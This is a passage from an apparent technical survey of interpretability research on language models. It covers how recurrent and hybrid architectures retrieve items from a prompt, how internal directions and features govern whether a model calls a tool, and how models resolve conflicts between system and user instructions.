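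To compare the mechanisms, Arora and colleagues changed the relevant key in the prompt, then used activation patching to restore the original state at one position between the first and second layers. In the attention and Based models, restoring the state at the value recovered the answer, so the first layer had stored the key at the value's position, as in an induction circuit. In Mamba and DeltaNet, only restoring the state at the final key recovered the answer, so the first layer had already completed the retrieval there.

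Mamba still works in two steps within that layer. Each Mamba layer begins with a short convolution, which mixes a position with the three before it. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task, the first layer's convolution carried information about the key to the position just after its value. The recurrent state then handled the retrieval. Mamba failed when Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or shrank its window to a single token. A convolution is therefore another route between positions that attention maps don't show.

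The result depends on the task as well as the architecture. In a second task, related items could be several tokens apart. Without convolutions, Mamba still learned this task, using two layers much as attention does.

### Gather and aggregate heads

Full-sized models show more similarity between architectures. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, first studied MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that a model answers with a letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a gather head that collects each option's content at its last token, a line break. One layer later, an aggregate head at the prediction position attends to these line breaks and gives the right option the most weight.

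Bick and colleagues removed every layer after layer 17, then removed every head in the last two remaining layers except this pair. The model still answered 66% of the questions correctly. Removing either head lowered this to about 25%, no better than guessing. The full model depends less on the pair. On a dictionary of 20 entries, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

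Recurrent layers also have heads, and the weight of each earlier position in a head's output can be calculated from the update formula. Using these weights, Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in Falcon-Mamba and Llamba, which have no attention layers. But the recurrent heads spread their weight over neighbouring tokens, so these models needed more heads. One aggregate head was enough for 98% of the cut-down Llama's score, while Llamba needed two for 95% and Falcon-Mamba four for 86%.

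A layer-swapping experiment supports the idea that aggregation is the weak point. Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a recurrent model separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting model scored 64% on tests of knowledge, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Replacing its layer 17 with Llama's raised the MMLU score to 50%. Replacing most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

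Hybrid models rely on attention for aggregation. In Zamba2-7B, disabling nine attention heads at the last position cut MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, although all recurrent layers still worked. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba models. Retrieval fell to 0%, and they concluded that it depends exclusively on attention. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that removing attention from Qwen3.5 harmed performance on retrieval questions more than removing the recurrent layers did, while the reverse was true for predicting ordinary text.

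These ablations show that hybrids need attention to retrieve an item, but not how the attention layer selects which item to retrieve.

### Recurrent layers build the query

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (November 2026) studied how information in a prompt reaches the output in Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H. Their prompts contain a dictionary of eight entries, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and a question such as "What is the value of mango?" The answer is already started with "The value of mango is", so the next token should be "wood". They also used a bulleted list and a version with each value before its key, with 100 prompts per format.

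Zeng and colleagues cut off Qwen3.5-9B after successive layers. Retrieval stayed at chance until the model kept layer 19 (counting from zero), an attention layer they call the reader. They then intervened on blocks, which are runs of consecutive recurrent layers. Removal sets a block's recurrent outputs to zero at every position but leaves its MLPs in place. Transplanting replaces the block's output at the last position with the output from a prompt that has the same dictionary but a different question. If that output determines what the reader looks up, the model should answer the other prompt's question.

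| Block in Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention to the right entry after removal | Transplants that redirect the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block (layers 0–2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Block before the reader (layers 16–18) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

With nothing removed, accuracy is 1.00 and 0.83 of the reader's attention goes to the right entry. Removing the block before the reader leaves the answers intact, even though almost none of the reader's attention then goes to that entry. Two later attention layers compensate, much like the backup heads in GPT-2, but the right value's logit lead over a wrong one falls from 23.8 to 11.6. In smaller models without this redundancy, the same removal lowers accuracy to 0.13 (Qwen3.5-0.8B) and 0.00 (Granite 1B). Transplanting the block's output redirected the answer in 0.97 to 0.99 of cases across the three formats, while transplanting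 any other block's output never did.

The removal test alone would have made layers 16–18 look dispensable. The two tests give different results because later recurrent blocks also carry a weaker signal about which key the question names. After removal, this weaker signal is still correct and is enough for the later attention layers. After a transplant, a strong wrong signal overrides it.

Zeng and colleagues call the block before the reader the Address block. To test whether it affects the reader's query or the dictionary's keys, they recomputed the attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. The reader still ranked the right entry first on every prompt when the keys were replaced, but on only about half of the prompts when the query was replaced, so the block mainly builds the query.

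The information comes from the block's recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the states of the three layers from one run to the other, and then had the model process the receiving prompt's last token. This redirected 99% of the answers. Copying only the block's input at the last position redirected none.

They call the first block the Encode block because it preserves the identity of each token. They changed "apple=red" to "apple=yellow" and then restored the first block's original output for "red", which made the model answer "red" in 98% of cases. Restoring the original token vector instead produced "red" every time, so the block adds nothing that the task requires. A linear map applied to each position separately could replace the block without loss of accuracy on the dictionary. Such a map moves no information between positions, so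 the first block's recurrence isn't necessary for this retrieval.

The drop to 0.01 after removing the first block is also weak evidence that the block has a special role in retrieval, because zeroing its recurrent outputs raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059, so the model could barely predict text. Venkatesh's ablations in layer 0 of Qwen2.5 had the same problem.

### Retrieval in two steps

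The question names the key in the dictionary task, but not in *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026). In one example, the prompt lists 17 facts, including that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asks where the ball is. The model first has to find "Alice", then use the name to find the garden.

Kale and colleagues copied the model's state at the last position from one story into another, where Alice was somewhere else. The model should shift towards Alice's place in the first story if the state held a finished answer, and towards her place in the second if it held only her name. In Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA hybrid, the name had its strongest effect just before the last attention layer, and the finished answer had the stronger effect just after it. Attention layers accounted for 95% of the change from name to answer, though they make up four of the 28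 layers that move information between positions. In all four hybrids tested, replacing some recurrent layers' outputs with those from a run about Bob shifted part of the search to Bob. This fits the division of labour between layers that Zeng and colleagues described, on a task with an extra step.

However, attention doesn't do all the retrieval. Nemotron-H has recurrent layers after its last attention layer, and Kale and colleagues replaced those layers' states with states from a prompt in which Alice's and Bob's places were swapped. The model's odds of answering with Alice's new place rather than her old one rose by a factor of 2.7. Swapping two places irrelevant to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. Four of seven hybrids showed this kind of effect.

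These late layers changed the probabilities of possible answers but usually not the top answer, because the last attention layer had already put the right place well ahead. Michalak and Abreu's "exclusively" is too strong, though attention still decides the answer in most cases. A model's design doesn't determine whether its late layers retrieve anything. A nine-billion-parameter NVIDIA model showed the effect, but the 12-billion-parameter model NVIDIA derived it from did not.

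### Exchanging blocks between families

Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H come from different developers and use different recurrent layers. Zeng and colleagues tested whether an Address block from one family could work in the other. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' internal states, without changing either model's weights. The table gives retrieval accuracy after they replaced the receiving model's block.

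| Block from → into | Nothing | Linear map only | Other model's block, recurrence off | Other model's block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

Granite 7B has two readers, each with its own Address block. In the third row, Qwen's block replaces both of Granite's blocks, and in the last row, Granite's two blocks replace Qwen's single block. For the last row, Zeng and colleagues truncated Qwen3.5-9B after its reader so that later layers could not make up for the loss. The truncated model scored 0.75 with its own block, so Granite's blocks restored little of the lost performance. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a computation spread over two blocks and the attention layer between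 them is harder to move.

In the first three rows, the controls show that a linear map alone can't replace the block, and neither can the other model's MLPs without its recurrence. The blocks must therefore perform interchangeable functions on this task. They could still use different internal steps, because any block would pass the test if it carried the name of the key to the last position in a form the linear map can translate. None of the controls used a recurrent block from elsewhere in the other model, so it is unclear whether another one would work as well as the Address block. Under the grades of sameness from the earlier section, the swaps support shared functional stages but not a shared algorithm.

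### From one block to several

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant tests on six Qwen3.5 models. The scores below are averages over the three prompt formats.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
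| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In models with up to 9B parameters, one block steers three readers because the first reader's result influences the later ones. In the two largest models, the first reader's result doesn't influence the later ones. Different blocks steer different readers, and no single block can redirect the models' answers.

Larger models don't always have more backup. The 27B model lost no accuracy without its five Address blocks, but the 35B model answered only about a third of the questions without its three. The 35B model is a mixture of experts that uses about three billion parameters per token. That design or its active size may explain the result better than its total size does, but one such model isn't enough to tell.

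### Position and content in hybrids

Hybrids also differ from ordinary transformers in how they use an item's place in a list. Enouen and Galhotra ran their patching test on three hybrids. A higher positional ratio again means that the model relies more on position to retrieve an item.

| Model | Attention layers | Positional ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | One in four, partial rotary encoding | 0.72 |
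| Granite-4.0-H 1B | One in ten, no position encoding | 0.60 |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | One in three, partial rotary encoding, window of 2,048 tokens | 0.59 |

Granite's ratio is surprisingly high. In the matched transformers of the previous section, removing rotary encoding from the global layers halved the ratio, and Granite has no rotary encoding at all. Its recurrent layers read the tokens in order, so they could supply the missing position information, but nobody has tested this explanation. The ratios for Granite and RecurrentGemma are less informative than Qwen's, because nearly half of those two models' answers fitted none of the three known mechanisms.

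Kale and colleagues found traces of retrieval by name and by list position in a single state, with the name having the stronger effect on average. When the two pointed to different places, the name's place ranked first among seven candidates in 35% of cases in Granite and 39% in Nemotron-H, compared with 14% expected by chance.

### Recall after fine-tuning

A hybrid has so few attention layers that it may lose its long-range recall if further training alters them. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observed this loss in hybrids converted from ordinary transformers, as described in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*. They fine-tuned the models on worked solutions to math problems, then gave them needle-in-a-haystack tests. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the nine-billion-parameter HypeNet on the middle of three difficulty levels.

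| Version of HypeNet-9B | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95.8 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| After worked solutions | 64.2 | 17.4 | 9.4 |
| Same, with old query and key weights | 100.0 | 44.0 | 19.6 |
| After ordinary instruction tuning instead | 97.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |

Zhou and colleagues blame the structure of worked solutions, in which each step depends mostly on the one before. They prove that in a simple model of such text, the training signal for an attention score shrinks exponentially with the distance between the two tokens. The query and key weights then become better suited to nearby tokens and less suited to distant ones. Measurements in the two-billion-parameter HypeNet showed roughly this decline.

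Restoring the old query and key weights in the attention layers recovered part of the lost recall but lowered the score on one mathematics test by about two points. In the smaller HypeNet, restoring only the value weights made recall worse. This suggests that the damage affects which positions the attention heads attend to, not what they copy from those positions.

Fine-tuning doesn't always cause this damage. After fine-tuning on a different set of reasoning traces, the five-billion-parameter HypeNet improved from 75.2% to 91.4% on the hardest test at 256,000 tokens, and restoring the old weights lowered its score to 79.4%. In HypeNet-9B, much of the loss remained after the old weights were restored. Zhou and colleagues restored weights only in the attention layers, so changes in the recurrent layers that help build the queries could account for some of the remaining loss.

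### From a dictionary to an agent's prompt

The dictionary task leaves out much of what makes tool choice difficult. Its answers begin by repeating the key, so the Address block's state has to carry the key ("mango") only a couple of tokens to the prediction position. In an agent's prompt, the user's request may be thousands of tokens back, behind tool results and earlier calls, and its trace in a recurrent state may have faded by the time the model chooses a tool. An earlier attention layer could retrieve the request, and the recurrent block could then carry it the rest of the way, but the dictionary prompts can't show whether this happens.

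A request also rarely contains the name of the tool it needs. "Do I need a coat in Paris?" requires the temperature tool but shares no words with its name, so the model has to infer what to look for before it can build a query. The questions about Alice are closer to this case, and there too the recurrent layers carried the result to an attention layer. But Kale and colleagues only studied models that could already answer at least 60% of such questions. *Physics of Language Models* reports that none of the hybrids trained in its experiments reliably learned to answer two-step questions, whatever their share of attention layers.

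The transplant test would work on tool prompts. Researchers could take one list of tools and two requests of equal length, and transplant the Address block's output at the token where the tools' names first differ. They could then repeat the test with increasing amounts of text between the request and the call to find the distance, if any, at which the recurrent layers stop determining which tool the reader finds.

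## How a prompt leads a model to call a tool or answer directly

A model has to choose whether to call a tool before it names one, and in the weather example that choice depends on its first output token.

### Call rates under different wordings

Rewording a prompt without changing the task can change whether a model calls a tool or answers directly. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave language models 504 multiple-choice questions about molecules, each in five wordings, along with tools that could compute every answer exactly. To use a tool, the model had to write a call as a line of plain text. For a question about the number of heavy atoms in a molecule, Qwen3-8B called the tool under four of the wordings. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted atoms in prose until its token budget ran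 out and got the answer wrong.

The table gives the average call rate in per cent. The number in brackets is the gap between the wordings with the highest and lowest rates.

| Set-up | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool description | 84 (43) | 50 (27) | 89 (22) |
| Second tool description | 97 (7) | 94 (6) | 100 (0) |
| Third tool description | 88 (34) | 64 (30) | 98 (11) |
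| First description, no instruction on answer format | 83 (35) | 68 (21) | 95 (8) |
| Model's native call format | 100 (0) | not tested | 100 (0) |

Rewriting the description of the same tools nearly doubled Phi-4's call rate. Moving the original description from in front of the question to the system turn changed each model's call rate by 24 to 51 percentage points under at least one wording of the question. After the move, Qwen3-8B called a tool under every wording of the molecule questions, but Llama's gap between wordings grew from 22 points to 52.

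Some wordings told the model to answer with the option letter only, which reduced tool calls in several models. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of cases under one such wording and in at least 61% under the other wordings with this instruction. It always called a tool when the instruction was absent. The wordings that produced the most calls mostly differed across the six main models, so comparing model families on a single wording could easily mislead.

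The native call format solved the problem only on some tasks. With it, Qwen3-8B's call rate still ranged from 24% to 84% on mathematics problems, where a calculator and an equation solver supply only intermediate results.

### The tool-call vector

Gong and colleagues looked for the internal state behind this decision. They compared coding requests that differ in one verb and found that the verb's effect moves to the prediction position by layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, as the first section described. The model had one tool, which writes a file. It produced the call marker in response to five execution verbs, such as "write" and "build", and text in response to five analysis verbs, such as "discuss" and "explore". The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect, using 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

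Patching copies everything that differs between two states, including details of the particular task. To isolate what the pairs have in common, Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between the states $h$ at the prediction position on entry to layer 24:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\big(h_i^{\text{execution}} - h_i^{\text{analysis}}\big).$$

This average is the tool-call vector. Before any intervention, the marker's mean logit was 25.11 on analysis prompts and 32.28 on execution prompts. Adding the vector to the analysis states raised the first figure to 32.50. The vector's sufficiency is the share of the original gap that it restores:

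$$\frac{32.50-25.11}{32.28-25.11} = \frac{7.39}{7.17} = 1.03 .$$

Subtracting the vector from the execution states lowered the logit to 24.80, giving a corresponding necessity score of 1.04. These scores don't account for the logits of competing tokens, but adding the vector also made the marker the top token on every analysis prompt, and after subtraction it wasn't the top token on any execution prompt. In a separate control, a random vector of the same length produced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, so most of the effect depends on the vector's direction.

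### What each part of the scaffold contributes

The verb acts on a tendency that the rest of the prompt has already set up. Gong and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold and measured the probability of the call marker, using both analysis verbs and neutral ones such as "handle" and "process".

| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
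| Role instructions and format template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Role instructions, filler text and format template | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and tool description | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

The format template alone makes a call almost certain, even though the prompt describes no tools. The template contains the marker used to detect calls, so the model may partly be copying it. Without the template, the marker almost never appears, but the model might still attempt a call in another format, which this measure would miss.

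Gong and colleagues conclude that the tool description makes calling depend on the request, but the table only partly supports this. Adding role instructions to the bare template widens the gap between neutral and analysis requests from 0.005 to 0.54, which is already most of the final gap. Adding the tool description then widens it to 0.85, while adding filler text of the same length instead widens it only to 0.58.

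The tendency to call a tool also depends on the message containing a task. With the full scaffold in place, the model never called a tool in response to an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question. It called one in 32% of cases when given a coding task without a verb, and in 87% when the task had a neutral verb.

Whether a verb in the request makes a tool call more likely depends on what the tool does. "Review" produced calls in 4% of cases when the tool wrote files and in 100% when it submitted reviews. "Write" produced calls in 100% of cases with the file-writing tool and in 34% with the review tool. The model must therefore compare the request with the available tool, but Gong and colleagues did not trace how it combines the two pieces of information.

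### How a request suppresses the call

A linear probe can distinguish execution requests from analysis requests at the prediction position as early as layer 1, but the two kinds of prompt hardly differ along the tool-call vector in the first fifteen layers. Most of the difference appears in layers 20 to 23, where MLPs write 78% of it and attention heads write 22%. Attention must have delivered the information about the verb earlier, and the MLPs convert it into a tendency to call the tool or not.

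This difference could arise because execution verbs push towards a call or because analysis verbs push away from one. To find out, Gong and colleagues split the MLP outputs into features with transcoders, the sparse substitutes for MLPs described earlier. The contribution of feature $f$ to the gap is

$$\kappa_f = \big(\bar a_f^{\text{execution}} - \bar a_f^{\text{analysis}}\big)\; w_f^\top \hat\mu_\Delta ,$$

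where $\bar a_f$ is its mean activation, $w_f$ the direction it writes and $\hat\mu_\Delta$ the tool-call vector scaled to length one. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on execution prompts and 3 on analysis prompts, and writes −0.5 along the vector. Its contribution is (1 − 3) × (−0.5) = 1. It widens the gap by holding the call back on analysis prompts.

Over the four layers, features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much as features that were more active on execution prompts. The execution features contributed most in layer 20, but in layer 23 the analysis features contributed more than four times as much. One feature in layer 23 promotes words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing".

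Gong and colleagues infer that the scaffold makes the model call tools by default, and that analysis verbs suppress this default while execution verbs leave it mostly intact. The 87% call rate with neutral verbs fits this account, but "handle" and "process" also sound like requests for action. Execution verbs also raise the call rate well above the 32% for a task with no verb.

Switching off five of the strongest suppressing features raised the tool-call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off random suppressing features from the same layers resulted in a rate of 2.5%. The experiment tested the five features only as a group. They account for 9% of the gap along the vector, so most of the suppression remains unexplained.

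In a broader test, the researchers swapped all MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 at the prediction position between the two prompts of a pair. Analysis prompts given outputs from execution prompts produced calls in 95% of cases. Execution prompts given outputs from analysis prompts still produced calls in 93%, although their states had moved about three quarters of the way towards the analysis side. Both results make sense if the threshold lies close to the analysis end, so that the model calls unless suppression is nearly complete. This would also explain why closing 9% of the gap was enough to trigger a call on almost a quarter of the prompts. When the researchers then restored only the original position along the tool-call vector, the call rates became 0% on analysis prompts and 100% on execution prompts. The MLPs therefore affect the decision mainly through this one direction.

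### Heads that read the format template

After layer 24, other components turn the state into the marker. Gong and colleagues identified three attention heads, one in layer 29 and two in layer 33, that add much more to the marker's logit on execution prompts than on analysis prompts. On execution prompts, the heads also attend more to the format template and less to the role instructions, although the template and instructions are identical within a pair. Adding the tool-call vector to analysis prompts brought the heads' contributions close to the execution level. The strongest head's contribution rose from 11.1 to 24.4, compared with 24.6 on execution prompts.

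Patching these heads has less effect than their direct contributions suggest. Copying the strongest head's output from execution prompts into analysis prompts raised the call rate only from 3.6% to 8.5%. Patching the head in layer 29 raised it to 21.3%, and patching the remaining one produced no new calls. Two heads in layers 25 and 28 contribute almost nothing directly, but patching them raised the rate to 40.4% and 36.1%, presumably by influencing later layers. A single MLP feature in layer 34, which is active at the boundaries of tool descriptions, produced calls on 37.0% of analysis prompts when set to its value from execution prompts. Patching the whole MLP layer produced calls on 41.0% of the same prompts.

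Searches for a small circuit did not find one. ACDC, the automated search described earlier, returned 18 components whose patched outputs restored the full score, but random sets of the same size restored 98% of it. In a separate ranking of edges, the top 2,000 edges included all 18 components but recovered none of the effect, while the top 100,000 recovered 81%. The decision passes through a single direction at layer 24, but many components help write and read that direction.

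### The same test in seven models

Gong and colleagues built a separate vector for each of seven models and tested it on three new sets of prompts. The first set covered web search, database queries and email, with the vector's length adjusted for each domain. The second came from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. For Qwen3-8B, these prompts had 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 tools. The third set contained requests without an explicit action verb, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". The last four columns show percentages.

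| Model | Layer, of total | Sufficiency | New domains, decisions changed | Long conversations, calls stopped | Long conversations, calls induced | No action verb, calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 0.97 | 87.7 | 61.3 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 1.03 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 70.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 of 40 | 0.97 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 of 32 | 0.84 | 91.1 | 88.4 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
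| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 of 32 | 0.92 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 69.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 25 of 40 | 0.90 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 35 of 40 | 0.81 | 43.0 | 95.5 | 45.0 | 35.5 |

In every model, the vector could both start and stop tool calls. Features active on analysis prompts contributed more than features active on execution prompts, by a factor ranging from 1.3 in Qwen3.5-9B to 3.3 in Qwen3-4B. In the five models without recurrent layers, MLPs wrote two to eight times as much of the vector as attention did.

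The late heads differ more. Gong and colleagues measured attention to the format template in the Qwen models and to the tool descriptions in Mistral and Granite, so "scaffold-reading heads" covers two kinds of behaviour. The layers differ as well. Layer 31, counting from zero, is the last layer of the two Qwen3.5 models. Patching the whole state that late almost always works, so it is weak evidence of where these models form the decision. The seven models, five of them from the Qwen line, share functional stages in the sense set out earlier, but it remains open whether they share an algorithm.

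Transfer is weakest in Granite. Its vector changed 43% of decisions in the new domains and stopped 35.5% of calls on requests without an action verb. At 1.5 times its original length, the vector stopped 88.5% of those calls, compared with 27.5% for a random vector, so the weak transfer may be partly due to the original vector being too short. Some of the perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a random vector at the same increased length stopped 73.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's calls.

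In long conversations, which are closest to real use, the Qwen3-8B vector stopped only 36.7% of calls. It lowered the marker's logit by 5.55 on average, usually not enough to put another token ahead. A random vector stopped 1.5% of calls, so the vector's direction still matters, but other factors evidently also support calling in these prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, the vector stopped calls easily but almost never induced them, even though the researchers built it from conversations in the same telecom domain.

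Another limit is that filtering the original pairs guaranteed the perfect contrast before intervention. In ordinary prompts, the decision to call a tool may depend on several weaker cues at once.

### Finding the direction without verb pairs

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found a similar direction without changing any verbs. They ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to call a tool, then subtracted the mean state of the lowest-ranked group from that of the highest-ranked group. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, adding twice this difference at layer 22 raised the call rate from 7% to 82%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. The method also worked in Qwen3-8B, a larger Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 E4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In the Qwen3-4B test, most of the extra calls went to suitable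 tools, which suggests that the direction affects whether the model calls a tool more than which tool it names.

Fixing the state's position along the direction had less effect than adding the vector. When Chen and colleagues set this position to three standard deviations above its mean for every question, Qwen3-4B-Instruct called a tool in only 16% of cases. They suggest that tool calling also depends on the differences between questions that this procedure erases. Another possible explanation is that the procedure shifted the state less than adding the vector did. In Gemma 4, the same procedure raised the call rate from 37% to 100%. Setting the position to zero, a common way to remove a direction, raised the call rate in both models because their average position was negative. Zeroing the direction to test whether tool calls require it could therefore cause calls instead of preventing them.

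Llama is missing from both sets of models, but an earlier paper by the same group, Chen, Siu and colleagues' *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), covers two Llama and three Mistral models. The models had to begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code", and the steering vector was the average difference between the model's internal states at the two kinds of heading. Using it to steer Llama 3.1 8B away from "Code" cut tool calls on mathematics problems from 1.93 to 0.35 per problem, and accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.3%. On questions that needed current information, a search vector reduced calls less, from 2.05 to 1.50, but accuracy fell more, by 11 points.

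The best layers were 45–60% of the way through all five models, earlier than most of the layers in the table above. The vectors for code, search and questions to the user shared few of their main components, and the states at tool headings did not align consistently with these vectors. This is hard to reconcile with one general direction for calling tools. The set-ups may explain the disagreement, since a heading already names the type of tool, while Qwen's call marker is the same for all tools. The researchers also took the vectors from example texts that GPT-4o wrote, so the states do not come from the models' own decisions.

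### Needing a tool and calling one

A model may represent that it needs a tool for a question and still not call one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a model as needing a tool for a question if that model failed at least once in ten attempts without one. Two Qwen3 and two Llama models made the wrong decision about whether to call a tool on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's errors were mostly unnecessary calls (38.2% of all problems, against 3.5% with a missed call), while Llama 3.1 8B's were mostly missed calls (30.1%, against 8.4% with an unnecessary call).

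Cheng and colleagues then trained one linear probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. Both worked fairly well on arithmetic, though need was harder to predict for factual questions. In most of the model's wrong decisions, the first probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. Using this probe to force or block the call marker cut wrong decisions on arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

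The researchers attribute the gap to the directions of the two probes, which are nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token. This is weak evidence, because two probes can have a small cosine similarity even when they predict the same thing. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used three methods to find a direction that predicts the same outcome in Llama 3.1 8B, and the average cosine similarity between the directions was only 0.02 to 0.30. Comparing two probes for need, trained on separate halves of the data, would show how much similarity to expect.

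A probe that predicts whether a model needs a tool may also rely on surface signs of difficulty, such as the length of an arithmetic expression, even if the model does not assess its own ability. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with tasks at three levels of difficulty. Before the first output token, its probes ranked tasks that needed a tool above tasks that did not with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six Qwen3 and Llama models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Within a single level, the scores were still between 0.83 and 0.96. However, each level mixes several kinds of task, so the probes could have learned which kinds usually need a tool.

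Without guidance, all six models called tools too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Instructions to use tools sparingly often removed useful calls along with useless ones, and in Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell more than twice as much per call removed on hard tasks as on easy ones. Sun and colleagues got better results by using the probe to choose an opening sentence for the answer, such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. *Beyond the Black Box* applies a similar idea to GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using sparse features before each of an agent's actions to predict whether it needs a tool.

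Chen and colleagues found that, without steering, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was about equally inclined to search for obscure and well-known facts. When they added their steering vector, the additional searches were mostly for obscure facts, and accuracy on a set of obscure questions rose from 29% to 56%. This suggests that the model already had information about whether a search was needed, but that this information affected the output only once the model's general tendency to call the tool was high enough.

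### System messages against user messages

The scaffold usually sits in the system turn and the request in the user turn, so a model also has to resolve conflicts between the two. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about format, language or style, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. When the system message contained one instruction and the user message contained the other, the models followed the system message in 10% to 96% of cases.

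System messages come first, and a model may favour text because it comes earlier or later. To account for this, the researchers also put both instructions in the user message and measured how often the model followed the first one. Compared with this baseline, the system role raised compliance with the first instruction by 45 points in Gemma 4 31B and 20 points in gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 15 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 29 in Llama 3.1 8B. It made almost no difference in Gemma 3 27B, whose chat template puts the system text into the user's turn.

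Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, traced such conflicts head by head. They used the direct contribution $c_{ti}(y)$ of source token $i$ to the logit of the first output token $y$, as defined in the section on attention, and added it up over each instruction:

$$\phi(S) = \sum_{i \in S} c_{ti}(y), \qquad S = \text{system instruction or user instruction}.$$

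One intervention enlarged the stored value vectors of the system instruction and shrank those of the user's instruction in every attention head where the user's instruction contributed more. On one set of conflicts between the two, this raised compliance with the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 10.1% to 74.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. On a related set, adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised Llama's compliance only from 6.6% to 10.8%.

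The edit comes after the model has processed the prompt, so it does not change the information other prompt tokens have already received from the two instructions. A direct route from the instructions to the output can therefore determine which instruction the model follows, at least when the edit strengthens one of them. Indirect routes may still carry some of the instructions' influence when the model runs without the edit. The edit also leaves keys unchanged, so it cannot show why the heads attended to the user's instruction.

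An earlier paper, *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), found signs of conflict in a model's early layers. System–user conflicts and conflicts between social cues, such as authority and consensus, appeared in separate parts of the internal state. The signs of system–user conflicts were stronger, but the model consistently resolved only the conflicts between social cues.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the state at the last prompt token predicts with a balanced accuracy of 97% which side of a conflict the model will follow. A classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the messages reaches 80%, so the state adds considerable information. But the direction that best separates the outcomes is not the best for steering. On four conflicts, adding it at layer 12 raised compliance only from 13% to 16%, while Balp-Straffon and colleagues reached 53% with the average of four directions,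 one per conflict. Even with this average, two of the eight combinations of conflict and assigned role barely changed. The model still did not write JSON or use the past tense when the instruction was only in the system message.

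## How tool descriptions lead to the choice of a tool

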